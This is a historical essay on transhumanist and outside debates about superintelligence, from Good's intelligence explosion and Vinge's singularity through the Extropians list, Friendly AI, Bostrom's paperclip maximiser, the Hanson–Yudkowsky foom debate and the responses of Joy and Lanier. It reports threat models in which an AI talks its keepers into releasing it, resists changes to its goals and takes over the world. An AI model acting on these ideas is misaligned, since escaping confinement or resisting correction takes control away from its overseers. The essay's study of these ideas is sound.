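# The debate over superintelligence inside and outside the transhumanist movement

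## Transhumanism, superintelligence and the people who argue about them

Transhumanism is both the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, and the movement that holds this view. Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Transhumanists began discussing it in an organised way around 1990 and have never agreed on whether anyone should build it. Computer scientists, philosophers, campaigners and the Pope have since joined the argument from outside the movement.

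Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can match people across roughly the full range of intellectual work. A superintelligence would far surpass them, and many writers expect it to follow soon after AGI.

### The name and the movement

The biologist Julian Huxley, first director-general of UNESCO, gave the word "transhumanism" its best-known early use. In his 1957 essay *Transhumanism*, he wrote that the human species could "transcend itself" as a whole, and he offered the word as a name for that belief. He had already used it in a 1951 lecture, according to the French study *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016). Huxley wanted people to explore human abilities, improve their social surroundings and learn techniques of spiritual development. He did not discuss thinking machines in the essay, and his goal was "man remaining man".

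The modern movement dropped that last condition. Max More, a British-born philosopher who moved to California, set out the current sense of the word in a 1990 essay. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More writes that people can use technology to reshape themselves until they become "something no longer accurately described as human". Transhumanists call the result a posthuman, a being descended from humans or made by them whose capacities far exceed those of present humans. More adds that Huxley's usage came to light only years after the movement had coined the word for itself. So Huxley and the transhumanists share a name and a general hope, but he influenced them less than this suggests.

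More and Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. They later founded the Extropy Institute, which *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) dates to 1992. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, wrote that history as a participant in the movement. "Extropy" was a metaphorical opposite of entropy, and extropianism was the early, mostly libertarian form of transhumanism that grew up around More. The institute held conferences, but Bostrom thinks its email list, the Extropians list, probably mattered more because it brought together people who had until then pursued life extension, space travel or the freezing of the dead in separate small groups. An online summit the institute held in 2004 led to the proactionary principle, More's rule that people must weigh what they would lose by restricting a technology as seriously as the technology's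 risks.

Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. They wanted to welcome transhumanists of all political views and to make the movement more academically respectable, without the "cultishness" that some critics had seen in it. By Bostrom's count, the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries in 2005. After the Extropy Institute closed, the association renamed itself Humanity+ and became the movement's central organisation.

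### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The argument for expecting superintelligence is older than any of these groups. Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, explained how machines could surpass people. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that "the survival of man" depends on building such a machine early. He guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. His reasoning runs as follows.

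1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and its successors could design better ones again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and it would leave human intelligence far behind.
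4. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Bostrom quotes the passage in his history without the final condition. Much of the later quarrel is about whether anyone can meet it.

The argument depends most on its third step. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but a machine that can design a better machine need not do so quickly. Suppose the first one takes a year to design its successor. If each later generation takes half as long as the one before, the total time (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … years) never exceeds two years, however many generations there are. If each generation takes twice as long because the easy improvements have gone, ten generations take 1,023 years. The four steps do not establish which pattern holds, or whether the actual pace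 would be somewhere in between. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to a predicted point at which smarter-than-human minds make change too fast or too strange to foresee. Vinge (1993) supported the prediction with an analogy in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought minds that ran such trials much faster still would differ from people as much as people differ from other animals. He saw four ways such minds could arise: a computer that becomes superhumanly intelligent, a large computer network that becomes so together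 with its users, a very close link between a person and a computer, or a biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge thought this could end in human extinction, and he expected the usual precautions to fail. A ban would fail because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a country that forbids it lets someone else get it first. Physical confinement would fail because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that set it free. Rules built into the machine's mind might work, but Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than a machine without them, and competition would then favour the dangerous version. He quoted Good's passage, including the condition that the machine be docile, but he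 did not believe that condition would be met, and wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge did think people had some choice over how to reach superhuman intelligence. He used the term "intelligence amplification" for work on interfaces and networks that make people and computers more capable together. He thought this was probably an easier route than pure AI, because nobody would have to work out what a mind is and then build one from scratch.

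Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, made this joining of people and machines central to his forecast. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) projected exponential trends in computing forward to human-level AI in 2029 and a singularity in 2045. He expected tiny devices in the brain to connect it to outside computers, and each person's thinking to become more and more non-biological until the biological part was the smaller share. After that, it would make little sense to ask who is human and who is a machine. Good's condition would then hardly matter, because the superintelligence would consist largely of former humans rather than a rival that people had to control. This thesis depends on the brain connections being ready before a separate machine becomes superintelligent, since otherwise people would face the situation Vinge described. A trend in the price of computing cannot show which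 will come first.

### Why one can hold either idea without the other

Huxley's essay already shows that a person can be a transhumanist without having a view about superintelligent machines. This remained true in the later movement. According to More, Kurzweil is the movement's best-known forecaster, but no specific prediction or technology is essential to transhumanism. Bostrom likewise writes that transhumanism "does not depend on" superintelligence or anything comparably radical, and points to embryo screening, drugs for memory and mood, prosthetics and anti-ageing medicine. In an essay on transhumanist values, he mentions superintelligent machines alongside space colonisation as a further theme, after longer healthy life and the end of disease. On these accounts, a transhumanist can want all the medical advances and still consider superintelligent machines a menace.

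People can also want superintelligence without being transhumanists. Good began from human survival, and his four steps do not require anyone to live longer or alter their body. The rival firms and governments in Vinge's argument against bans want the next advance because a competitor might get it, and they need no opinion on human enhancement.

The two ideas nevertheless turn up together, seemingly for two main reasons. One is a shared theory of mind. According to More, most transhumanists accept some form of functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so the same mind could in principle run on brain cells or on something else. Anyone who believes this has grounds to expect both that people could move their minds into computers and that computers could have minds of their own. The other reason is practical, since a superintelligence might do research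 that would otherwise take generations. *What is Transhumanism?*, the movement's collectively written FAQ, says that the vast majority of transhumanists expect superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology within a hundred years, and that a wide range of applications would follow swiftly. But in 2005 Bostrom found transhumanists divided over whether AI would bring any sudden change.

### Objections to the premise, the means and the aim

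People who object to superintelligence are often objecting to different things. It helps to ask what would make them stop.

Some critics object to the premise, claiming that superintelligence is incoherent, impossible or remote. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where a minority of the participants suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed. If so, a brain might have had ten billion times the computing power of the computers of the day. Vinge accepted that there might never be a singularity if this minority was right, or if the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle were right in their arguments against machine minds. Searle, though, denied only that a computer understands anything merely by running a program. A machine might outdo people at every task without understanding any of them, so a working superintelligence would not refute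 him as it would the workshop minority.

People who object to the means accept that superintelligence may be desirable but say that it is being pursued too fast, unsafely or under the wrong leadership. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, argues that nobody can inspect the inner workings of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, well enough to know why they do what they do. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports his conclusion that a superintelligence built by such methods would lead to human extinction. He sees no reliable method of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Such a method would answer his objection, but not a complaint about power. Writers at Critical Posthumanism, a site critical of the movement, ask whose version of human enhancement people are enacting and in whose interest. The same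 question can be asked about superintelligence, and it is also an objection to the means, though the remedy would be political.

Some critics object to the aim itself and think people should not seek superintelligence even if they could make it safe. A person might think, for example, that succession, the replacement of humanity by artificial minds as the leading form of intelligence, would be a loss however gently it happened. Building a machine and proving it safe would not give this person a reason to change their mind. The attitude is old. Bostrom mentions medieval scholastics who thought alchemy ungodly at a time when alchemists were trying, among other things, to create small artificial humans in test tubes. He connects such views with the Greek idea of hubris, according to which some ambitions are "off-limits and will backfire if pursued". The phrase combines two complaints. If an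 ambition is off-limits, it is wrong even when it succeeds, but the prediction that it will backfire is an objection to the means, which a good enough safeguard could meet. Many critics of superintelligence make both complaints.

Critics with different objections can propose the same remedy. Relinquishment, which means giving up a line of research because its results seem too dangerous, appeals both to people who would resume the work once it was safe and to people who never would.

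### Who counts as an insider

Objections to superintelligence come from transhumanists as well as outsiders. *What is Transhumanism?*, the movement's own FAQ, warns that a superintelligence with goals indifferent to human welfare "could cause our extinction". It lists this among the existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and calls it "unduly optimistic" to put the chance of some such disaster, from any source, below 20 per cent. This is a fairly strong objection to superintelligence as a means, in a document that its writers intended as a consensus statement of transhumanism.

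Two of the best-known critics of the race to superintelligence came out of the transhumanist movement, which first hoped for it. Yudkowsky, one of the people the FAQ credits, was an enthusiast for superintelligence on the Extropians list before he turned against building it, and in 2025 he published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and wrote the 2014 book that brought the warning to a wide public.

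Membership was loose from the start. The Extropians list attracted people who, as Bostrom puts it, "were not necessarily joiners", and he names the economist Robin Hanson and the programmer Hal Finney among the more thoughtful regulars. Max More writes of transhumanists "whether or not they apply that term to themselves". The Mindplex reporter, who claims a place in "the transhumanist camp", describes a growing tension between transhumanists and "doomers" but lists Yudkowsky as one of the icons of transhumanist futurism in the same article. Yudkowsky has a history as an insider, and he still favours using technology to make people more intelligent, which is a core transhumanist aim. He is an outsider only if membership requires support for building superintelligence now, and neither More's definition nor the FAQ's requires this.

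## The Extropians mailing list and the first disputes, 1990s to 2008

People on the Extropians list mostly agreed that machines would one day outthink humans. In the 1990s they argued about how suddenly this would happen, and the argument about safety came a little later. Speed matters for safety because a slow change would let people correct their mistakes as they go, while a sudden one would require them to get the first machine right.

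### Hanson and More on speed

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson complained that talk about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to test the idea. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of it. I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky and Freeman Dyson were invited but sent nothing. Thirteen others sent comments, Vinge replied to them, and for two weeks in September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list.

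In his comment, Bostrom separated three claims that people used one word for. Progress might become almost vertical, someone might create a superintelligence, and the world afterwards might be impossible to predict. He thought the first two could be true without the third, and he disliked the third because it stopped people from thinking further. People who believe they can know nothing about the outcome have no reason to try to make it good.

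In his own comment, Hanson criticized the feedback loop in Good's argument. Suppose an engineer repeatedly makes itself 1 per cent smarter. If each improvement is as hard as the last, and a smarter engineer works proportionally faster, then each step takes slightly less time than the one before, and an infinite series of steps takes only 101 times as long as the first. Hanson thought the assumption of constant difficulty was wrong, because people usually make the easy improvements first. Students learn the most valuable ideas early and gain less from later years of study. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating. Better software had made chip engineers far more capable, but chips did not improve any faster, because they had also become harder to design.

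He also argued from growth economics that a cleverer or faster worker lowers the cost of some kinds of production, which gives the economy a one-time jump in output but need not make later growth any faster. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson had already asked what explosive growth would require. He distinguished a slow mode, in which human impatience limits the rate of return, from a fast mode, in which only the world's wealth limits investment. Historical trends suggested a switch to the fast mode in about a century and a half. A new technology might bring the switch forward, but only if it greatly raised the return on investment.

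Max More expected human-level AI to come, but he doubted two of Vinge's predictions about what would happen next. One was that superintelligence would follow almost automatically. More argued that faster hardware would give a fast human-level mind, but that mind would still have a limited imagination, struggle with long chains of reasoning and have to wait for the results of its experiments. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and their cognitive scientists had not managed to raise it. A community of researchers can also make up for slow individual thinking by dividing the work. More thought that large improvements in intelligence would require better ideas about it, and might take years, decades or even centuries.

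His other doubt was that a superintelligence, once it existed, would transform the world within days or weeks. Here he named several kinds of friction:

- A superintelligence would need plenty of money.
- It would need other agents to cooperate with it, including people, companies and other machines.
- Physical changes would take time, unless advanced nanotechnology and robotics had arrived first.
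- It would mostly have to work at the pace of the slower organisations that dominated the economy.
- Institutions are sticky. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to redesign the way they worked.

More also thought that a lone superintelligence would not speed up the world economy much. In his forecast, which he called "a Surge, not a Singularity", superintelligence would come mainly from closer integration of people and machines. That integration could spread superintelligence widely and make change faster, though still continuous.

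Some of these frictions might slow a superintelligence more than others. Any mind, however clever, has to wait for an experiment to finish. Needing other people's money and consent is a serious obstacle only to a mind that cannot easily obtain them, and a superintelligence might be very good at this. More's example of business computers also concerns firms run by humans, who had to learn what the machines were for. His argument is therefore a good reason to expect delay while a superintelligence works through existing institutions, but a weaker reason to think it would have to work through them.

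Vinge soon softened "unknowable" to "qualitatively less understandable". Hanson then took timing to be the central issue in a post headed *Singularity* (1998). When the list discussed timing (Finney, Hanson and colleagues 1998), Hanson raised two facts that are hard to explain if progress depends on the speed of thought. Progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and over the past century computers had become vastly faster without speeding progress up much. Hal Finney replied that computers might still do too small a share of the world's thinking to matter, and that this would change within decades. He imagined laboratories producing ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Hanson answered that there had always been more ideas than anyone could put to use.

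Hanson said the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager. Yudkowsky argued that human researchers were doubling computer speeds about every two years. If the researchers were themselves computers, each doubling would halve the time needed for the next, and speeds would reach infinity in four years. Hanson replied that the number of people working on computer hardware had grown over the decades without shortening the doubling time, though he asked the list whether anyone had figures for this. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

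Yudkowsky conceded that the scenario was only an illustration. He thought the reality would be faster, because the scenario left out nanotechnology and any improvement in the quality of thought. Another member, Damien Sullivan, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and that this loop had produced steady exponential growth.

Vinge declined to defend one timetable. He distinguished a "hard takeoff", meaning a sudden one, from a "soft takeoff", and said that if he had to bet, he would bet on a very hard takeoff. He thought the second most likely outcome was no singularity at all, because programmers might never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Hanson then gave up. As far as he could see, Vinge's concept was that big changes would come when superhumans did, and it did not include Vinge's dramatic opinions about speed.

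### Yudkowsky's case for hurrying

Yudkowsky wanted more speed rather than a debate about it. In November 1996 he announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the list in a post headed *Sites*. He said the essay included an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Within weeks, members were posting under the heading "Singularity-worship". One objected that the curve of intelligence might level off at some universal point. Yudkowsky (1996) replied with a technical definition of smartness that covered what a mind finds obvious, what it can invent and what it can comprehend.

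In a blunter comment for Hanson's discussion two years later, he wrote that his "first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity", and that he would side with the superintelligences if he had to choose. He reasoned that he could not work out the ultimate good himself, so he should aim for more intelligence first. In his view, superintelligent minds would be better at discovering the good, more likely to be moved by it and better able to bring it about. If exterminating people turned out to be wrong, he thought, such minds would realise it and stop.

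He acknowledged that he "could be suicidally wrong" if morality was arbitrary and depended on the observer, but he opposed building fixed goals into an AI as a safeguard. A machine told to serve humans might come to count robots as humans, or to understand "serve" as "exterminate". He preferred an AI whose goals rested on logic alone, because he thought that if its reasoning went wrong, its goals would collapse and it would stop working.

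Yudkowsky, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), later reconstructed the full argument he had held in 1997. It ran roughly as follows.

1. Either life has a meaning, so that some outcomes really are better than others, or it has none.
2. If it has none, building a superintelligence is no worse than doing anything else, so this possibility makes no difference to the decision.
3. If it has one, humans have spent thousands of years failing to agree on it and probably need a superintelligence to find it.
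4. A superintelligence that discovered what it should do would do it.
5. So people should build a superintelligence.

The fourth step is the premise he dropped. He said in 2008 that he had thought of "should" as a kind of pure compulsion, so that any mind that derived it would be bound by it. He had also assumed, without saying so, that whatever could compel any mind in this way was what humans mean by "right". Without these assumptions, a machine can be extremely intelligent and understand human morality perfectly well, but have no interest in acting on it.

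Yudkowsky warns that he was relying on memory and could not bear to reread his old writing, but his 1998 comment supports his account because it contains the same reasoning. Bostrom had also rejected the premise in that discussion, calling it a mistake to think that a sufficiently intelligent being would revolt and take up some worthy goal. He thought such a tendency was at most a fact about human psychology, and he saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches. He found this reassuring at the time, because a superintelligence would have the values its makers gave it unless they made a serious mistake, and it was hard to imagine anyone choosing that goal.

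### Friendly AI and the reversal

Yudkowsky changed his mind in stages. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he set out the resources and actions needed to reach the singularity and proposed an institution to pursue it. The Singularity Institute followed in July 2000. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he treated an AI's goals as an engineering problem. He used "Friendly AI" to mean systems that make real-world plans and whose actions benefit humans without harming them.

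A design for Friendly AI could not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or believing false information, because a machine that kept improving would outgrow both. The designers also had to assume that they could not restrain it by force. They therefore had to give it the right goals. Yudkowsky hoped that a perfect Friendly AI would act well even if all its programmers had misunderstood what acting well meant, because it would understand what they had been trying to achieve.

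Yudkowsky considered a sceptic's objection that resembles the later paperclip story. Someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and it converts the solar system into computing hardware, wiping out humanity in the process. He replied that everyone in the audience knows this is unfriendly, so their judgement must rest on something in their minds, and an AI that fully understood that complexity might avoid the disaster without any compromise in its design. This reply is weaker than it looks, because an AI could understand the judgement without sharing it. His 1997 argument has the same gap.

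In 2001 Yudkowsky still thought the work could go ahead. He wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) that in late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw that, so far as they were coherent, they would have killed everyone. He had already acknowledged the problem of Friendly AI, but had not really believed that failure could happen. He had also argued that a project that slowed down for safety would lose to others that did not. He now saw that even the best available project could be too poor to work, and he resolved not to proceed until he positively knew it was safe.

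Yudkowsky still wanted a superintelligence but objected to building one before solving the problem of its goals. The institute changed its purpose too. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described the institute's aim as lowering the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, responded to the 2008 essay in a comment. He thought that people who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who insisted on solving it beforehand was unlikely to build AGI first. Another commenter replied that there was no point in being first to build a machine that would destroy everything. Both can be right, because a less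 cautious project could finish first and build an unsafe machine. The commenter did not explain how a cautious project could prevent this.

### Bostrom and the paperclips

Meanwhile, the mistake Bostrom mentioned in 1998 had become central to his work. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity could die out. His example was a machine that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. The machine pursues a means to an end as if nothing else mattered. Bostrom doubted that anyone could stop technological progress altogether, so he advised slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them.

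Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes a superintelligence whose top goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. The example combines the claim that a very intelligent machine can have any final goal, including a stupid one, with the claim that it would resist attempts to change that goal, because a machine with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. Such a machine could be dangerous without hating humans, since people and everything they depend on are made of material it could use.

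Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom objected to how people might build superintelligence, not to building it. He wanted the first superintelligence to have a philanthropic top goal, and he preferred it to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because it could help humanity survive nanotechnology while the reverse was much less likely. In the same year, in "Astronomical Waste", he estimated what humanity loses by delaying its expansion into space.

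The origin of the paperclip example is uncertain. According to Mindplex, the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg and Yudkowsky each said at an online debate in January 2026 that he might have come up with it. Bostrom made it famous. His park bench example of 1998 and the Riemann Hypothesis scenario that Yudkowsky discussed in 2001 already had the same structure, so the paperclip example may have come out of years of discussion among people who read the same mailing lists.

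An obvious objection to the example is that nobody would give a superintelligence such a silly goal. Yudkowsky answered that the makers could choose a sensible goal and still get a silly one. In 2004 he described an AI trained to make humans smile that ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiling faces. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had proposed that machines learn to recognise human happiness, thought this unfair. In a passage quoted in *Magical Categories* (2008), he says that a system better than humans at reading faces, voices and body language would not mistake a molecular smiley face for a happy person.

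Yudkowsky argued in that essay that a machine learns its goal from a limited set of examples, and many different goals fit the same examples. A picture of a real smile fits both "happy human" and "object shaped like this", and the difference shows only once the machine can make things that were never in its training. By then it might well be able to identify which goal its makers had meant. Hibbard's reply shows that a capable machine could make this distinction, but his argument also requires the machine to act on it.

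### Libertarians and democrats

The early extropians distrusted government. More's first statements of extropian principles included "spontaneous order", an idea he took from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought markets and other undirected systems coordinate people better than planners do. More later replaced it with the broader "open society", but the extropians kept their reputation as libertarians.

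James Hughes, an American sociologist who became executive director of the World Transhumanist Association, offered a left-wing alternative that he called democratic transhumanism. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) he argued that people have a right to enhance themselves, but that only democratic governments can make the technologies safe and give everyone access to them. He thought a market alone would leave the benefits with the rich. He also argued that citizenship should depend on personhood rather than on being human, which would protect great apes and any future self-aware machines.

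In his comment for Hanson, Sandberg had been less worried about inequality. He noted that new technologies seemed to be spreading faster. Mobile phones in Sweden, for example, went from yuppie toy to everyday object in about a decade. Trade also gives an advanced group a reason to share what it knows, since better-informed partners make better customers. But he thought the outcome depended on whether technologies spread faster than new ones appeared, and he did not claim to know whether they would. If superintelligence greatly sped up invention, Hughes's concern would be harder to dismiss.

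The two camps also differed over machine intelligence. Yudkowsky's 2001 table of contents marks regulation and relinquishment with minus signs and selective support for safer work with a plus. He put his hopes in a small group of competent programmers. In a summary headed *Creating Friendly AI*, Alex_Altair explains the urgency partly by the growth of computing power, which lets people with less understanding build an AI by brute force but helps less with making one friendly.

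In a 2008 essay on millennial thinking, Hughes compared hopes and fears about the singularity with religious expectations of the end of the world. He thought such expectations could make people passive, or persuade a few that they alone could save everyone, and that both attitudes drew attention away from public regulation. He too objected to the means, and he looked to governments for the remedy. His objection does not answer Yudkowsky's technical problem, because an elected government can also build a machine with the wrong goals. However, Yudkowsky's 2001 plan did not give the public much say in what the right goals were.

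### Could one AI overtake the world?

By 2008 Hanson expected something much faster than More's surge. A blogger at Econlib (2008) quoted his forecast that, if the next great transition resembled the farming and industrial revolutions, economic growth would speed up by a factor of between 60 and 250. The world economy, which doubled about every 15 years, would then double in a week to a month, although his own multiples give three weeks to three months. Hanson thought brain emulations, which are detailed copies of human brains running on computers, would speed up growth across the whole economy.

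Late that year Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the matter on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they both wrote for. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished the exchange as a book. "Foom" is a word for a sudden intelligence explosion. They agreed that machine intelligence would be enormously important and dangerous, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should be working on making it friendly. Hanson thought they disagreed most about whether a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

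Yudkowsky argued partly from human evolution. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same structure, but only humans have reached the Moon. He took this as evidence that a modest change in design can produce a huge change in power. He also argued that a self-improving AI would differ from every earlier inventor. Human brains stayed much the same while human tools improved, but each improvement to the AI would make it better at making further improvements. He compared this with a nuclear pile, in which the reaction dies away if each neutron produces slightly fewer than one successor on average, and grows without outside help if it produces slightly more. On this view, an AI project could look unimpressive for years and then pull far ahead of all the others.

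Hanson found this too abstract. He asked readers to imagine a company that makes tools so good that it can use them to make better tools, and pointed out that real companies have tried this without taking over the world. New ideas leak, competitors copy them, and a firm usually does better buying most of what it needs than making everything itself. He had told the Extropians list in 1998 that progress in AI seemed to depend on many little insights that take years to accumulate, whereas Yudkowsky counted on a few big ones. If Hanson was right, no single project could supply enough insights to get far ahead of the rest of the world.

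Sandberg had set out in 1998 what it would take to achieve total dominance through a technology. The owner would have to be far enough ahead to prevent anyone from developing a rival, able to detect every attempt, and willing to use its advantage even against desperate opponents. It would also have to be impossible to counter the technology with another one, or simply by hiding. The United States did not achieve such dominance with nuclear weapons. Sandberg expected superintelligence to follow a lot of research and early prototypes from competing groups, so he thought it unlikely that a single group would win.

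Yudkowsky could accept the history and deny that it applied, because neither the United States nor any toolmaker had been able to redesign its own mind. But that left him without a close precedent for his own view. He later identified the key issue in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligent a mind becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself. In 2008 no AI did enough of its own design work for anyone to measure those returns.

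## Bill Joy and Jaron Lanier in 2000

The Extropians had been arguing about superintelligent machines for most of a decade before the subject reached the wider public. In April 2000, *Wired* magazine ran "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Later that year Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, published a long attack on the beliefs of many of his colleagues. Both men were responding partly to *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), in which Ray Kurzweil made many of the forecasts he later developed in *The Singularity Is Near*. Joy found the forecasts believable and wanted people to stop the research, while Lanier did not believe them and thought that believing them was doing harm.

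### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy said his unease began with a conversation with Kurzweil in 1998. He took from Kurzweil the expectation that computing power would keep growing exponentially and that people might merge with their machines. He took from the roboticist Hans Moravec the grimmer possibility that robots would displace humans as a stronger species displaces a weaker one.

According to Dixon (2000) in *Manifest Technology*, Joy worried about three technologies: robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which means building materials and machines molecule by molecule. Joy thought they differed from nuclear weapons in two ways. First, a nuclear bomb requires rare materials and large factories, whereas the new technologies might require little beyond knowledge and a cheap computer, so a small group could do enormous damage. Second, unlike bombs, their products might copy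 themselves. If one machine and each of its copies made a new copy every hour, there would be over a trillion machines after 40 hours, provided the raw materials lasted, and their makers would have very little time to correct a mistake.

Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, distinguished two disasters in Joy's essay. In one, machines learn to improve and reproduce themselves and then displace humanity. In the other, people stay in charge and someone uses cheap software to design an epidemic. The second disaster does not require a superintelligence, so that part of Joy's argument does not depend on Kurzweil being right about machine minds.

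Joy also described a way of losing control without any attack or accident. He quoted a passage he had found in Kurzweil's book by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people between 1978 and 1995. Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people can. If people let the machines make the decisions, society may come to depend on them so heavily that switching them off would be suicide. If people keep control, a small elite will own the machines and have no use for everyone else. Joy condemned the murders, and one of the bombs had badly injured a friend of his, but he thought the argument needed an answer, and he was right that a murderer can make a sound argument. However, Kaczynski assumes that only an elite could control large systems of machines, which a democratic transhumanist like James Hughes would dispute.

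Joy concluded that people should give up the most dangerous research by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His main precedent was biological weapons, which the United States gave up before an international treaty banned them in the 1970s. He wanted similar agreements with inspections, and an ethical oath for scientists. The precedent is mixed, since the Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly ran a large weapons programme.

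### Lanier's case against the believers

Lanier called the view he criticized "cybernetic totalism" and divided it into six beliefs. The first three are that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, that people are nothing more than such patterns, and that subjective experience is unreal or unimportant. The fourth is that something like Darwinian evolution explains all creativity, and the fifth is that faster hardware will make software better as well as faster. The sixth is that computers will soon master physical matter and life, perhaps around 2020, and that being human will then become impossible or very different.

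Lanier argued about the second and third beliefs with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, among others. Opponents like Dennett told him that experience was an illusion, produced by a part of the brain that models the rest. He answered that an illusion is itself an experience. He admitted that he could not prove computers would never have experiences, and said that his refusal to give them moral standing ultimately rested on faith. Even if he was right about experience, that would not rule out superintelligence, and neither does Searle's argument about understanding.

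Lanier's argument about software is a stronger objection to Kurzweil's forecast, and he asked readers to judge it separately. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files. His much faster laptop in 2000 had to run overnight, because there was more to index and the work often grows faster than the amount of data. If a task takes four times as long whenever the data doubles, a computer 100 times faster can handle only ten times as much data in the same time. Large programs also accumulate old code that nobody dares to change.

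Some of Lanier's colleagues hoped that a program would grow large enough to rewrite the system it ran on. Lanier replied that in every known example, the parts of a system that change quickly cannot change very much. Germs, for example, soon become resistant to drugs but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He saw no evidence that faster hardware could overcome these problems without unforeseen intellectual achievements.

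The later history of AI has weakened this argument. Developers of large language models trained networks on huge amounts of text without having to write out the rules of language, and the results improved greatly as they used more computing power. Lanier could call the training methods one of the unforeseen achievements he had mentioned, but the hardware mattered far more than he had expected.

Lanier's complaint about culture does not depend on how capable machines become. Alan Turing had proposed counting a machine as intelligent if a judge cannot tell it from a person in conversation. Lanier pointed out that the judge might have become less intelligent. He thought this happened every day on a small scale, as when Americans borrowed money they did not need in order to improve the credit ratings that crude programs calculated for them. In his view, people who believe that machines are becoming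 minds put up with bad software and stop holding its makers responsible. He wrote that there is "no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility". But Joy worried that people could release a machine they then could not stop, and this could happen even if they were fully responsible for releasing it.

Lanier's own fear was that the very rich would use biotechnology to become almost a separate species. If software stayed bad, he expected anti-ageing treatments to be so expensive that only the very rich could afford them. He also thought bad software might save humanity, because it would make new biological weapons just as hard to design.

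Kurzweil partly agreed with Lanier. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he sided with him against people who dismiss subjective experience and praised his enthusiasm for what computers could do for people. He added that it was not always clear that Joy's manifesto had such a positive half.

### Who would own a machine god

By 2026 Lanier was applying the same criticism to much more capable systems. In a lecture, he objected to talk of AI as a thing that acts, because it is made of human work (Brown University, *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI*, 2026). Boran (2026) expresses the same idea in her title, *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*.

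This view raises the question of who profits from AI. Lanier had earlier discussed, in *The Myth Of AI*, the human translators whose work supplies the examples that translation programs use. People may say that the translators are helping the AI, he argued, but the profits go to whoever runs the computers. He compared this to telling labourers that they are building a pyramid for a god when they are building it for an elite.

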